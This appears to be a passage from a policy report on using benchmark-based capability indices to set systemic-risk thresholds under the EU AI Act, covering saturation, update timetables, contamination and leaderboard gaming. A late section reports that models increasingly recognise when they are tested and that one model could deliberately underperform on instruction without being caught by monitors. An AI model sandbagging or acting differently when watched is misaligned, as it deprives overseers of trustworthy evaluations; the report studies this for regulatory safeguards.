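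The Bayesian method offers a further safeguard. Each of its plausible sets of values includes a capability value for every model, so an official can count how often the candidate scores above the reference model. A rule could require this in, say, 90% of the sets before a model joins the class. A refit that moved a model by half a point would then rarely change its classification in a clear case, although some models would fall close to the 90% line.

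### Is one scale enough?

All of this assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI's own evidence for this is fairly strong. Its page on benchmark correlations reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and still 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a model that does well in one field usually does well in others.

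The exceptions follow a pattern, however. The second dimension that Burnham found in Epoch AI's data, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, also appears in the single-scale model's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, than *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. So adding several coding tests to the index will tend to raise Claude models relative to Gemini models, and adding a few image tests will tend to lower them.

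People fit on the scale even less well, because no single ordering of the tests from easy to hard can be right for both people and many AI models. Most people solve ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easily but do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models show the reverse pattern.

For this reason, researchers outside Epoch AI built a version with four scales in 2026. They also included human groups as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each test draws on its own mix of four skills, which the researchers named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering (mostly old, saturated tests). The four-scale version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did. It put the leading models above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but probably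 below human experts in fluid intelligence.

Comparisons with people would make a threshold easier to explain than a number like 162. But there are too few data to determine four scales without added assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of skills. To get consistent results, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The assumption about model families would be hard to defend in a classification dispute, because a developer could object that its new model was put in the class partly because of how its older models performed.

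For now, a single general scale with separate domain scores looks more workable. A regulator could also publish each model's largest prediction errors to show where the general score describes that model poorly.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic has built its own version of the index from Epoch AI's public code. The online reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Anthropic introduced this version in the safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, it uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because the internal and public data are only sparsely linked.

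Under this formula, if only a few models have taken both public and internal tests, the estimated difficulty of the internal tests relative to the public ones depends entirely on those models' scores. In the earlier example, model A was the only link between tests 1 and 2. If it had scored 0.18 on test 2 instead of 0.27, perhaps because of a poor prompt, the estimated difficulty of test 2 would have been half a unit higher, and so would the estimated capability of every model that had taken only test 2. Adding more internal tests would not correct such an error if the same few models provided the link.

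Pinning Anthropic's and Epoch AI's versions to the same two models at 130 and 150 would not make their scores comparable either. Those two models would score the same on both versions, but scores could still diverge above 150, where the newest models are. The versions also measure different things, because Anthropic's hundreds of internal tests give more weight to whatever it chooses to test. A score of 165 on Anthropic's version therefore can't show whether a model has reached a threshold of 165 on Epoch AI's, and the same caution applies when Anthropic compares its index values with training loss. To convert scores between the versions, a regulator would need results on both sets of tests for a good number of models from several developers, and Anthropic would have to let it run the internal tests.

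## How often should the tests, weights and thresholds be updated?

Freezing the scale keeps a legal threshold stable, but a frozen table describes the leading models less well every month. Four parts of the table go out of date at different speeds.

A model's scores can change even if the model stays the same, because testers find better prompts and tools or correct a faulty test. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI when Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI analysed its launch. By November its score was 169, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The switch to the Bayesian method may explain about one point of the increase, since it changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

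A threshold set at the leading model's score goes out of date fastest. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 8 July 2026. The set of benchmarks usually lasts longer. Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Weights change whenever the benchmarks do, and weights derived from the data also change when new models are added to the table.

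### How quickly do benchmarks wear out?

Benchmarks have been saturating quickly for years. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks introduced in 2019, within 18 months. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a more recent case from the International AI Safety Report, in which accuracy on PhD-level science questions rose in 15 months from 33%, close to guessing, to 70%, the level of an expert.

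*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) collected published results on 52 reasoning benchmarks. At least one model family had reached 80% on 27 of them, including nearly all those released before 2025. But 80% is a low threshold for calling a test saturated, because a test can still separate models quite well at that score. Under the ECI formula, a given error in the score at 80% causes an error in estimated capability only about 1.6 times as large as it would at 50%.

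The 2026 results weaken that objection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Neither test can now show how much better the next model is.

METR's time horizons have a similar problem, although they have no maximum score. In April 2026, Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not tell the upper limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could shift an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI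 research were also becoming harder to measure.

Replacement tests are getting more expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to measure how long tasks take a person, so timing one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds that the people who write hard questions must work near the limit of human ability in their field.

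Researchers may also stop using a benchmark before it saturates. In a 2022 count reproduced in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, only 51% of 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. A regulator that relies on other people's tests could lose one this way.

### What happened to the six proposed benchmarks?

Even a sensible list of benchmarks can go out of date quickly. When Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote their proposal for the Joint Research Centre, they already had doubts about two of its six benchmarks.

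| Benchmark | Their view in 2025 | Evidence of its condition |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Possibly almost saturated | Artificial Analysis removed it from its index in January 2026 |
| GPQA-diamond | Clearly not saturated in February | Leading models had passed 90% by the end of the year, and Artificial Analysis later dropped it as saturated |
| MATH-level-5 | Apparently not saturated in February | o3-mini scored 95.2% in the proposal's own table |
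| HumanEval | Plausibly saturated by May | o3-mini scored 97.0% in the same table |
| SWE-bench Verified | The standard test of coding agents | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 |
| MLE-bench lite | Suitable for the same reasons | No comparable public audit seems to exist |

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to check a model's fix for each of its 500 tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. The audit covered 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

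The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the tasks they examined, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the whole benchmark. In 49 of them, the hidden tests rejected working fixes because they required details that the task never specified, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI selected the audited tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% figure should not be applied to all 500 tasks in the benchmark.

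OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some task descriptions or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information from the software's later release notes. Scores therefore partly measured how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

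OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If the Commission had adopted the proposal's list and followed OpenAI's advice, it would have had to replace its coding test twice.

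### Would the proposed saturation rule have worked?

Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models are all within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, which is 100% for most tests. This rule would have kept MMLU in the table indefinitely. It requires three models to score at least 99%, but around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Lee reports that leading models have stayed between 88% and 93% since 2024, and developers have stopped publishing their MMLU scores.

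The proposal lets the regulator lower the ceiling when a test contains errors. With a ceiling of 93.5%, the rule would apply once the top three models all scored at least 92.5%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 still scored more than two points below that, after the test had largely stopped being useful.

The true ceiling is also difficult to find. On SWE-bench Verified, subtracting the 82 faulty tasks gives a ceiling of 83.6%, so the benchmark would not have counted as saturated at a best score of 80.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's automated review found 200 broken tasks and its human reviewers found 249, which would put the ceiling at 72.6% or 65.9%. The best model had already scored 80.3%, above both of those ceilings. Some broken tasks can still be passed because their tests are weak and accept incomplete fixes.

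The number of questions in one percentage point also varies by test, from about 140 on MMLU to two on GPQA-diamond and half a task on the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified that the proposal recommends. All three models would need perfect scores in a single run on that version.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, uses a better criterion. It treats a benchmark as saturated when the scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models. A regulator could apply this by giving the leading models the same questions and checking whether their scores differ by more than the margin of error. It should also test last year's leader, because today's leaders may score alike only because they are equally capable.

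Even this saturation rule needs a minimum gap between scores. On 14,000 questions, the sampling error of a single score is about a quarter of a point, so the 1.5-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on MMLU would count as a real difference. Lee thinks gaps within the 88–93% range could be noise, but that noise would have to come from something other than sampling, such as different prompts. No saturation rule detects leaked questions, so the regulator needs a separate check for them.

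### What the six-month cycle covers

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating four things every six months: the benchmarks, the thresholds, the resulting list of covered models, and the instructions for running each test. Their list leaves out the weights, although the regulator has to change them whenever it adds or removes a benchmark.

Saturation changes how much each benchmark affects the ranking, even if the weights stay the same. If two of four equally weighted benchmarks saturate, every leading model gets nearly the same points from them, so the order of those models depends mostly on the other two. Each of these then has about half the influence on that order, although its published weight is still 25%.

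Recalculating the weights has its own risks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analyses 39 models and 14 benchmarks, uses the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time to measure how well a test separates them. As this standard deviation approaches zero, the test becomes useless for methods such as PCA. The proposal's formula also divides each weight by the standard deviation, so a nearly saturated test can get a larger weight per point.

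For example, HumanEval's standard deviation in the proposal's table is about 24 points, because the table includes many weak models. If the regulator kept only recent models and the standard deviation fell to 3 points, each point on HumanEval would count eight times as much, assuming nothing else in the formula changed. One more correct answer out of 164 would then move the aggregate score by about 0.10, twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. PCA would probably reduce the test's weight somewhat, because scores that are mostly noise correlate less with other tests, but the regulator shouldn't rely on that. It needs a written rule for how long old models stay in the table.

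Hobbhahn and colleagues say updates should set the threshold between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable model outside that group. This rule is circular, because someone must decide which models belong to the group before calculating the threshold that is supposed to determine membership. A fixed rule, such as setting the threshold a certain distance behind the leading model, would avoid this.

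The testing is affordable. At the proposal's limit of $1,000 and three working days per benchmark, testing 40 models on six benchmarks would cost at most $240,000 and take at most 720 working days, and the three-step test would cut both. But *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, warns that many benchmark frameworks are slow and complicated to set up, and that an evaluation can take weeks or months. An evaluation that long would use up a good part of each cycle.

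### How far does the frontier move past a fixed threshold?

According to Epoch AI, the leading ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. At that rate, a fixed threshold set at the leading score would be 7 points behind after six months, 14 after a year and 28 after two years.

Index points are hard to interpret on their own. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that, when the index launched in 2025, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a 14-point gain corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or tasks about seven times as long.

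Suppose a regulator had set its threshold at 150, GPT-5's score, when that model came out in August 2025. The last two columns are based on Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

| Time since August 2025 | Expected lead over the threshold | Equivalent increase in task length | Actual lead | Models at or above 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 6 months | 7 points | 2.6 times | 6.2 points (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 8 |
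| 12 months | 14 points | 7 times | 12.5 points (Claude Fable 5) | 38 |
| 24 months | 28 points | about 50 times | – | – |

The threshold would have covered eight models from three developers after six months and 38 models from ten developers after twelve. The count of 38 would be lower under the EU guidance on versions of the same model. The threshold in the proposal's example would be much further out of date, because GPT-4o has an ECI of about 129, which is 45 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

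The two-year figure is the least certain. Epoch AI found that several different curves fit the data well, so it can't give a precise growth rate. Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November was close to the top of the 90% range that the trend implied for that week, about 164 to 174. This shows that a threshold can fall behind faster than the average suggests, though one high score isn't enough to show that progress has sped up.

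### How long does a legal change take?

The AI Act requires the Commission to change the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks "when necessary", through delegated acts. Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states and then notify Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment before notifying them.

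Public comment and the objection period therefore take about four months, or seven with an extension, on top of the time needed to draft the act. Parliament and the Council can shorten the wait by saying early that they won't object. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 5 points in four months and 8 in seven. With a six-month cycle, one update could still be waiting for approval when the next was due.

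Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If the Commission set a threshold at the level of today's leading model, an open-weight model might reach it at about the time it became law.

The Commission could save time by putting a rule in the delegated act instead of a number. The delegated act might define the threshold as a fixed distance behind the leading model on a published scale and specify when to recalculate it. Parliament and the Council would then review the rule once, and the AI Office would apply it. It is unclear how much the Act allows the Commission to leave to later calculations, and a company could challenge the arrangement in court.

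Article 52(5) creates a separate delay for providers. Once the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, its provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The request must give new, detailed and objective reasons, and if the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months. So if the Commission designated a model in January and raised the threshold in February so that the model no longer met it, the provider couldn't ask for a reassessment until July. The Act sets out this procedure only for designated models, so a table that classifies models by score would need its own rule for removing the classification.

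### Should the threshold move with the frontier?

The wording of the Act favours a moving threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, and systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. A model that once led the field but is now far behind no longer fits the definition very well. The AI Office also has limited staff, and a threshold that covered 38 models after a year would leave less time for the newest ones, whose risks are least understood.

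Supporters can also argue that the same ability becomes less dangerous over time. Software companies fix the weaknesses that last year's models could find, and once many equally capable models are available, regulating one of them prevents little harm.

A threshold set seven points below the leading model, a gap equal to about six months of progress, would have been 155.5 in early August 2026 and would have covered 15 models instead of 38. It would no longer have covered GPT-5, released less than a year earlier, or any of Google's models.

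But GPT-5 would have been just as capable as when it entered the class. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the leading open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A threshold that follows the frontier could miss a model like GLM 5.3 from the start. The duty to protect a model from theft would also lapse when the model left the class, even though a thief would still get the same abilities.

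A purely relative threshold also ties one company's duties to another's product launch. In October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, and the highest score before Fable 5.2 was 169. A threshold seven points below the leader would have been 162, and both models would have been in the class. When Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with 174, the threshold would have jumped to 167, releasing Google's model because Anthropic had launched a better one. (Epoch AI changed its method between the two sets of scores, which could shift a close result like this by a point.)

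The safety case against automatic release seems stronger. Much of the work the Act requires, such as adversarial testing, happens around the launch, so a provider gains fairly little when an old model leaves the class. Meanwhile, the public loses incident reports and security duties for a model that people still use. It would be better to move the threshold for new models and keep existing ones in the class until the regulator has examined them. The separate limits for dangerous skills should stay the same unless the danger changes. If a court ruled that old models could not be kept in the class based on their original scores, the Commission could still designate individual ones under Annex XIII.

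### Fixed dates or events?

With fixed dates, companies know when the rules might change, and nobody has to decide whether an update is due. But scores can rise a lot between dates. Fable 5.2 raised the leading score by five points in one day, which is about four months of progress at the average rate.

The alternative is to update when something specific happens, as the Act's phrase "when necessary" suggests. Possible triggers include a saturated test, an audit that finds many faulty questions, evidence of contamination, or a set rise in the leading score. Audits would trigger reviews quite often. Of the eight benchmarks whose verdicts Epoch AI announced in October, one passed, three were flawed, and four did not provide enough information to judge. OpenAI says AI agents now make flaws easier to find, so more tests will probably fail.

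A trigger based on scores is hard to define because the scores can be revised later. Suppose the regulator had promised to review the threshold whenever the leading model gained seven points, starting from GPT-5's 150. GPT-5.4 Pro would have triggered a review in March 2026 with 158.6, and GPT-6 Astra another in September with 166. Fable 5.2 would have triggered a third just two months later, in November, by scoring eight points above Astra's original score. But Epoch AI had by then revised Astra's score to 169, which reduced the gain to five points, too few for a review. A regulator that uses such a trigger should calculate it on the frozen version of the scale.

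Updates triggered by events also leave room for argument. A company whose model is just below the threshold could call every flaw trivial, or claim to have found a serious one whenever an update would hurt it. Making most changes on regular dates, with an emergency procedure for broken or leaked tests, would limit these disputes.

### How bank rules and price indices handle updates

Bank regulators already classify companies by a weighted score. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes a list of global systemically important banks every November. Banks on it must hold extra capital. The method comes from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, and uses 13 indicators in five categories worth 20% each: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would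 be to replace. For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of large banks:

Indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / total for the sample

A bank with a weighted average of at least 130 joins the list, and supervisors can add others by judgment. The cut-off is fixed, but it works as a relative threshold because the scores measure each bank's share of the totals. A bank with 1.4% of every total scores 140. If the totals grow by 10% and the bank stays the same size, its score falls to about 127, below the cut-off. That makes some sense for banks, since the damage from a failure depends partly on the bank's share of the financial system, but a model's ability to help someone break into a computer doesn't shrink when a better model appears.

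The timetable for banks is much too slow for an AI table. The November 2024 list used data from the end of 2023 and set capital requirements from January 2026. In AI, a two-year delay would equal 28 ECI points. The timetable works for banks because they change slowly and need time to raise capital.

The Basel Committee changes the method less often than the Board changes the list. It originally planned to review the method every three years. It published a revised version in July 2018, to take effect in 2021, and in April 2020 postponed the start to 2022. In November 2021 it replaced the three-year cycle with continuous monitoring. An AI regulator could also revise its method separately from its table, so that companies can't reopen debate over the whole method each time officials update the table.

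Price indices show how to change weights without breaking a series. A consumer price index weights goods and services by their share of household spending. Statistical offices in the EU update these weights every year, starting with the January index. They calculate December prices under both the old and the new basket so the two series join without a jump. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has updated its weights every January since 2023, instead of every two years, using spending data from two years earlier.

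The weights stay fixed within the year, but the items can change. When a shop stops selling a tracked product, the statisticians replace it without waiting for January. An AI regulator could likewise replace a leaked test at once with a reserve test already linked to the scale, and leave the weights alone until the yearly review. A legal threshold would also suit the American index's rule that unadjusted figures are final once published, except for corrections of errors, because pensions and contracts depend on them.

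Price statisticians can use household spending to set new weights, whereas an AI regulator has nothing comparable to show how much mathematics should count relative to programming. A yearly timetable would make changes predictable, but officials would still have to justify the weights.

### A possible timetable

For an AI table, these precedents and the current pace of progress suggest something like this:

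| Part of the table | Regular update | Earlier update if |
|---|---|---|
| A model's scores | When the model is released | Better testing methods or a corrected test change the result materially |
| Benchmarks | Review every six months, replace yearly | Questions leak, or an audit finds serious faults |
| Weights | Yearly, together with the benchmarks | The regulator has no suitable reserve test |
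| Threshold for new models | Every six months, by a rule fixed in advance | The leading score jumps by more than a set amount |
| The method itself | Every three years | A court or a major error requires it |

A six-month cycle still lets the threshold fall behind. If the regulator sets it seven points below the leading model, at the current pace the gap would grow to about 14 points by the next update. Setting it closer would reduce the average gap but leave out more of the leading models on the day of each update.

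## How can developers distort their scores, and what can be done about it?

Many of the scores in a benchmark table may come from companies with an interest in the result. On a commercial leaderboard, a developer gains from a high score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI. Under a legal threshold, a developer may gain from a low score, because a model below the threshold avoids the extra duties.

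### When do the two pressures cancel?

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage developers from lowering their own scores. The proposal's benchmarks are the ones companies use to advertise their models, so a company that lowers its scores makes its product look weak.

This deterrent works best for a model far above the threshold. In the proposal's table, o3-mini scored 3.107 against a threshold of 0.993, so OpenAI would have needed embarrassingly low scores to take it out of the class. The deterrent almost disappears close to the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B was only 0.115 above it, so about seven more wrong answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have freed Alibaba from the extra duties. Few customers would have noticed, since a drop of 3.5 percentage points is no bigger than the test's ordinary sampling error.

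The pressures also don't cancel out when the regulator and the customers see different scores. A developer could report results for a basic version with little reasoning time, then sell a version with more reasoning and better tools. Testing a different version can also raise a score. In 2025, Meta optimised a version of Llama 4 for conversation and entered it on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. That version ranked high, but Meta never released it, and the ordinary version did much worse.

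Few customers choose a model for its score on a biological weapons test, so developers have hardly any commercial incentive to score high on dangerous skills to offset the legal incentive to score low. The separate limits for these skills therefore need stronger checks than the general score. The three-step test has a similar weakness, because a single low result ends the process, and one low score damages a company's reputation less than low scores on everything.

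A company might also avoid the threshold by building a weaker model. That isn't a distortion, because the low score is correct.

Inflated scores can also cause legal errors if they belong to the model that sets the threshold. If the threshold is seven points below the leading score, inflating that score by three points would raise the threshold by three points and could release several competitors from regulation.

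### What happened on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a chess-style rating for each model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 17 points above another wins about 52% of the votes between them, and a model rated 38 points above wins about 55%.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

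Choosing the best of several results raises the expected score even if all the variants are identical. If each rating has a random error with standard deviation s, the best of two is on average 0.56s too high, the best of ten 1.54s and the best of 50 about 2.25s.

The team tested this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

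LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can still benefit from random error by publishing the higher score.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias disappears as new votes come in.

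These figures differ mostly because each side counts different things. Random error alone would produce a gain of roughly eleven points with that many votes. If the variants really differ in how well they please voters, the gain is larger and new votes won't remove it. LMArena considers that larger gain legitimate, since the leaderboard is helping developers find their best model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that LMArena's first public reply had ignored the main problem, which is that companies have an incentive to game the leaderboard if they can enter dozens of models and publish only the best.

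The two sides also disagree about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When the team trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so the result doesn't show the same gain on the Arena itself. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and the paper discloses that most of the research team works at Cohere, which competes on it.

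LMArena says every developer may test variants in advance. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. A regulatory table has no stream of new votes to correct a lucky result, so its maintainers have to prevent selective reporting before a score is entered. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at a time.

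If a legal threshold applied, a developer would report its lowest result. On the earlier assumptions, the average of three runs on GPQA-diamond has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the model's inconsistency alone. The lowest of ten such averages would be about 2.6 points too low, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large on that test. Developers should therefore have to name the exact version before the official test and report every run.

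### How much does contamination raise scores?

Contamination can raise a score without anyone intending it. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), the 2020 evaluation of GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, and contamination has increased over time.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four Chinese base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

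They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions. The benchmarks shown here are the closest to the four in the Joint Research Centre proposal. All figures are percentages.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval questions leaked | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| GPQA-Main questions leaked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
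| MMLU-Pro questions leaked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| MATH-500 questions leaked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average without credit for leaked questions | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when scores are adjusted for memorised questions. The adjusted score is too low, though, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%, and its real programming ability is surely somewhere in between. The test also misses questions that a model has seen but doesn't recite, so a leak rate of zero doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the benchmark's questions.

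The same paper reports signs of leaks in later training. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, an agent can't see the checks that grade its work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stated hidden requirements from these checks while solving 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1. An AI model identified these cases, so the counts may include mistakes. On 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, Kimi's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when testers changed the requirements or the starting code. Some of that drop may be because the changed tasks were harder.

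Controlled experiments better show how many points exposure adds. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) created 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a secret fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the secrets for a different half of the tasks, so for every task one version had been trained on the secret and the other hadn't.

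Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. Rewording the tasks still left a gain of 3.2 to 10.3 points, and changing their underlying structure left 2.8 to 5.6. So rewording leaked questions doesn't make them safe to use again. These gains can't serve as a general correction, since real benchmark questions don't depend on arbitrary secrets. But the same gain on HumanEval would raise the proposal's aggregate score by 0.06 to 0.21, more than the 0.05 that separates GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

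*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found an effect of similar size with real benchmarks. A small model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% when trained on 15,000 clean examples. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 61.2%, so contamination produced part of the gain from that training with far fewer examples.

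*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that most of the valid information in a partly contaminated test comes from the few questions that are both hard and unexposed. A regulator could therefore still get some use from a leaked test by scoring only those questions, but the sampling error would be larger with fewer questions.

### Do some developers inflate more than others?

Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the ECI understates the lead of closed models. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers may report only their favourable results. Its own tests and the independent leaderboards limit this bias because their results are published whether or not they are favourable.

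The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar evidence when it retested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4, which did better on DeepSeek's own evaluations than on CAISI's. The blog Live in the Future puts the model two months behind the leading American models on DeepSeek's figures and eight months behind on CAISI's. That six-month difference would use up the whole margin of a threshold set seven ECI points behind the leader.

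This doesn't show that DeepSeek inflated its scores, because the two sides used different tests. A company naturally reports the tests its model does well on. According to Live in the Future, CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that are hard to contaminate, one with partly private questions and one that CAISI built itself. But CAISI is part of the US government, and US companies came out ahead, so a test by a third country would be stronger evidence.

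### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The developer may not have intended any resulting distortion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of ordinary coding work inside the company, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, up from 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the real traffic behind the simulation, although that traffic came from several models. In separate tests by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, the rate was 41.1% at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how the model would otherwise behave.

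Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a smaller change. The online notes *Evaluation Awareness* report that comments about being tested rose by about 30% compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

These findings come from tests of behaviour, and they apply less directly to capability scores. A multiple-choice science question is obviously a test, but recognising it as one does no harm unless the model then deliberately underperforms. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* notes research showing that developers can make models underperform. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so when told to, without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This result does not show whether the model tends to underperform without being told to.

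OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, testers can treat the result much like one from a contaminated test. It repeated its coding comparison using only cases where neither model showed awareness of being graded. In those cases, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer serious problems than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. A regulator could run the same check on capability scores, but the check would miss any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

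### What each safeguard catches

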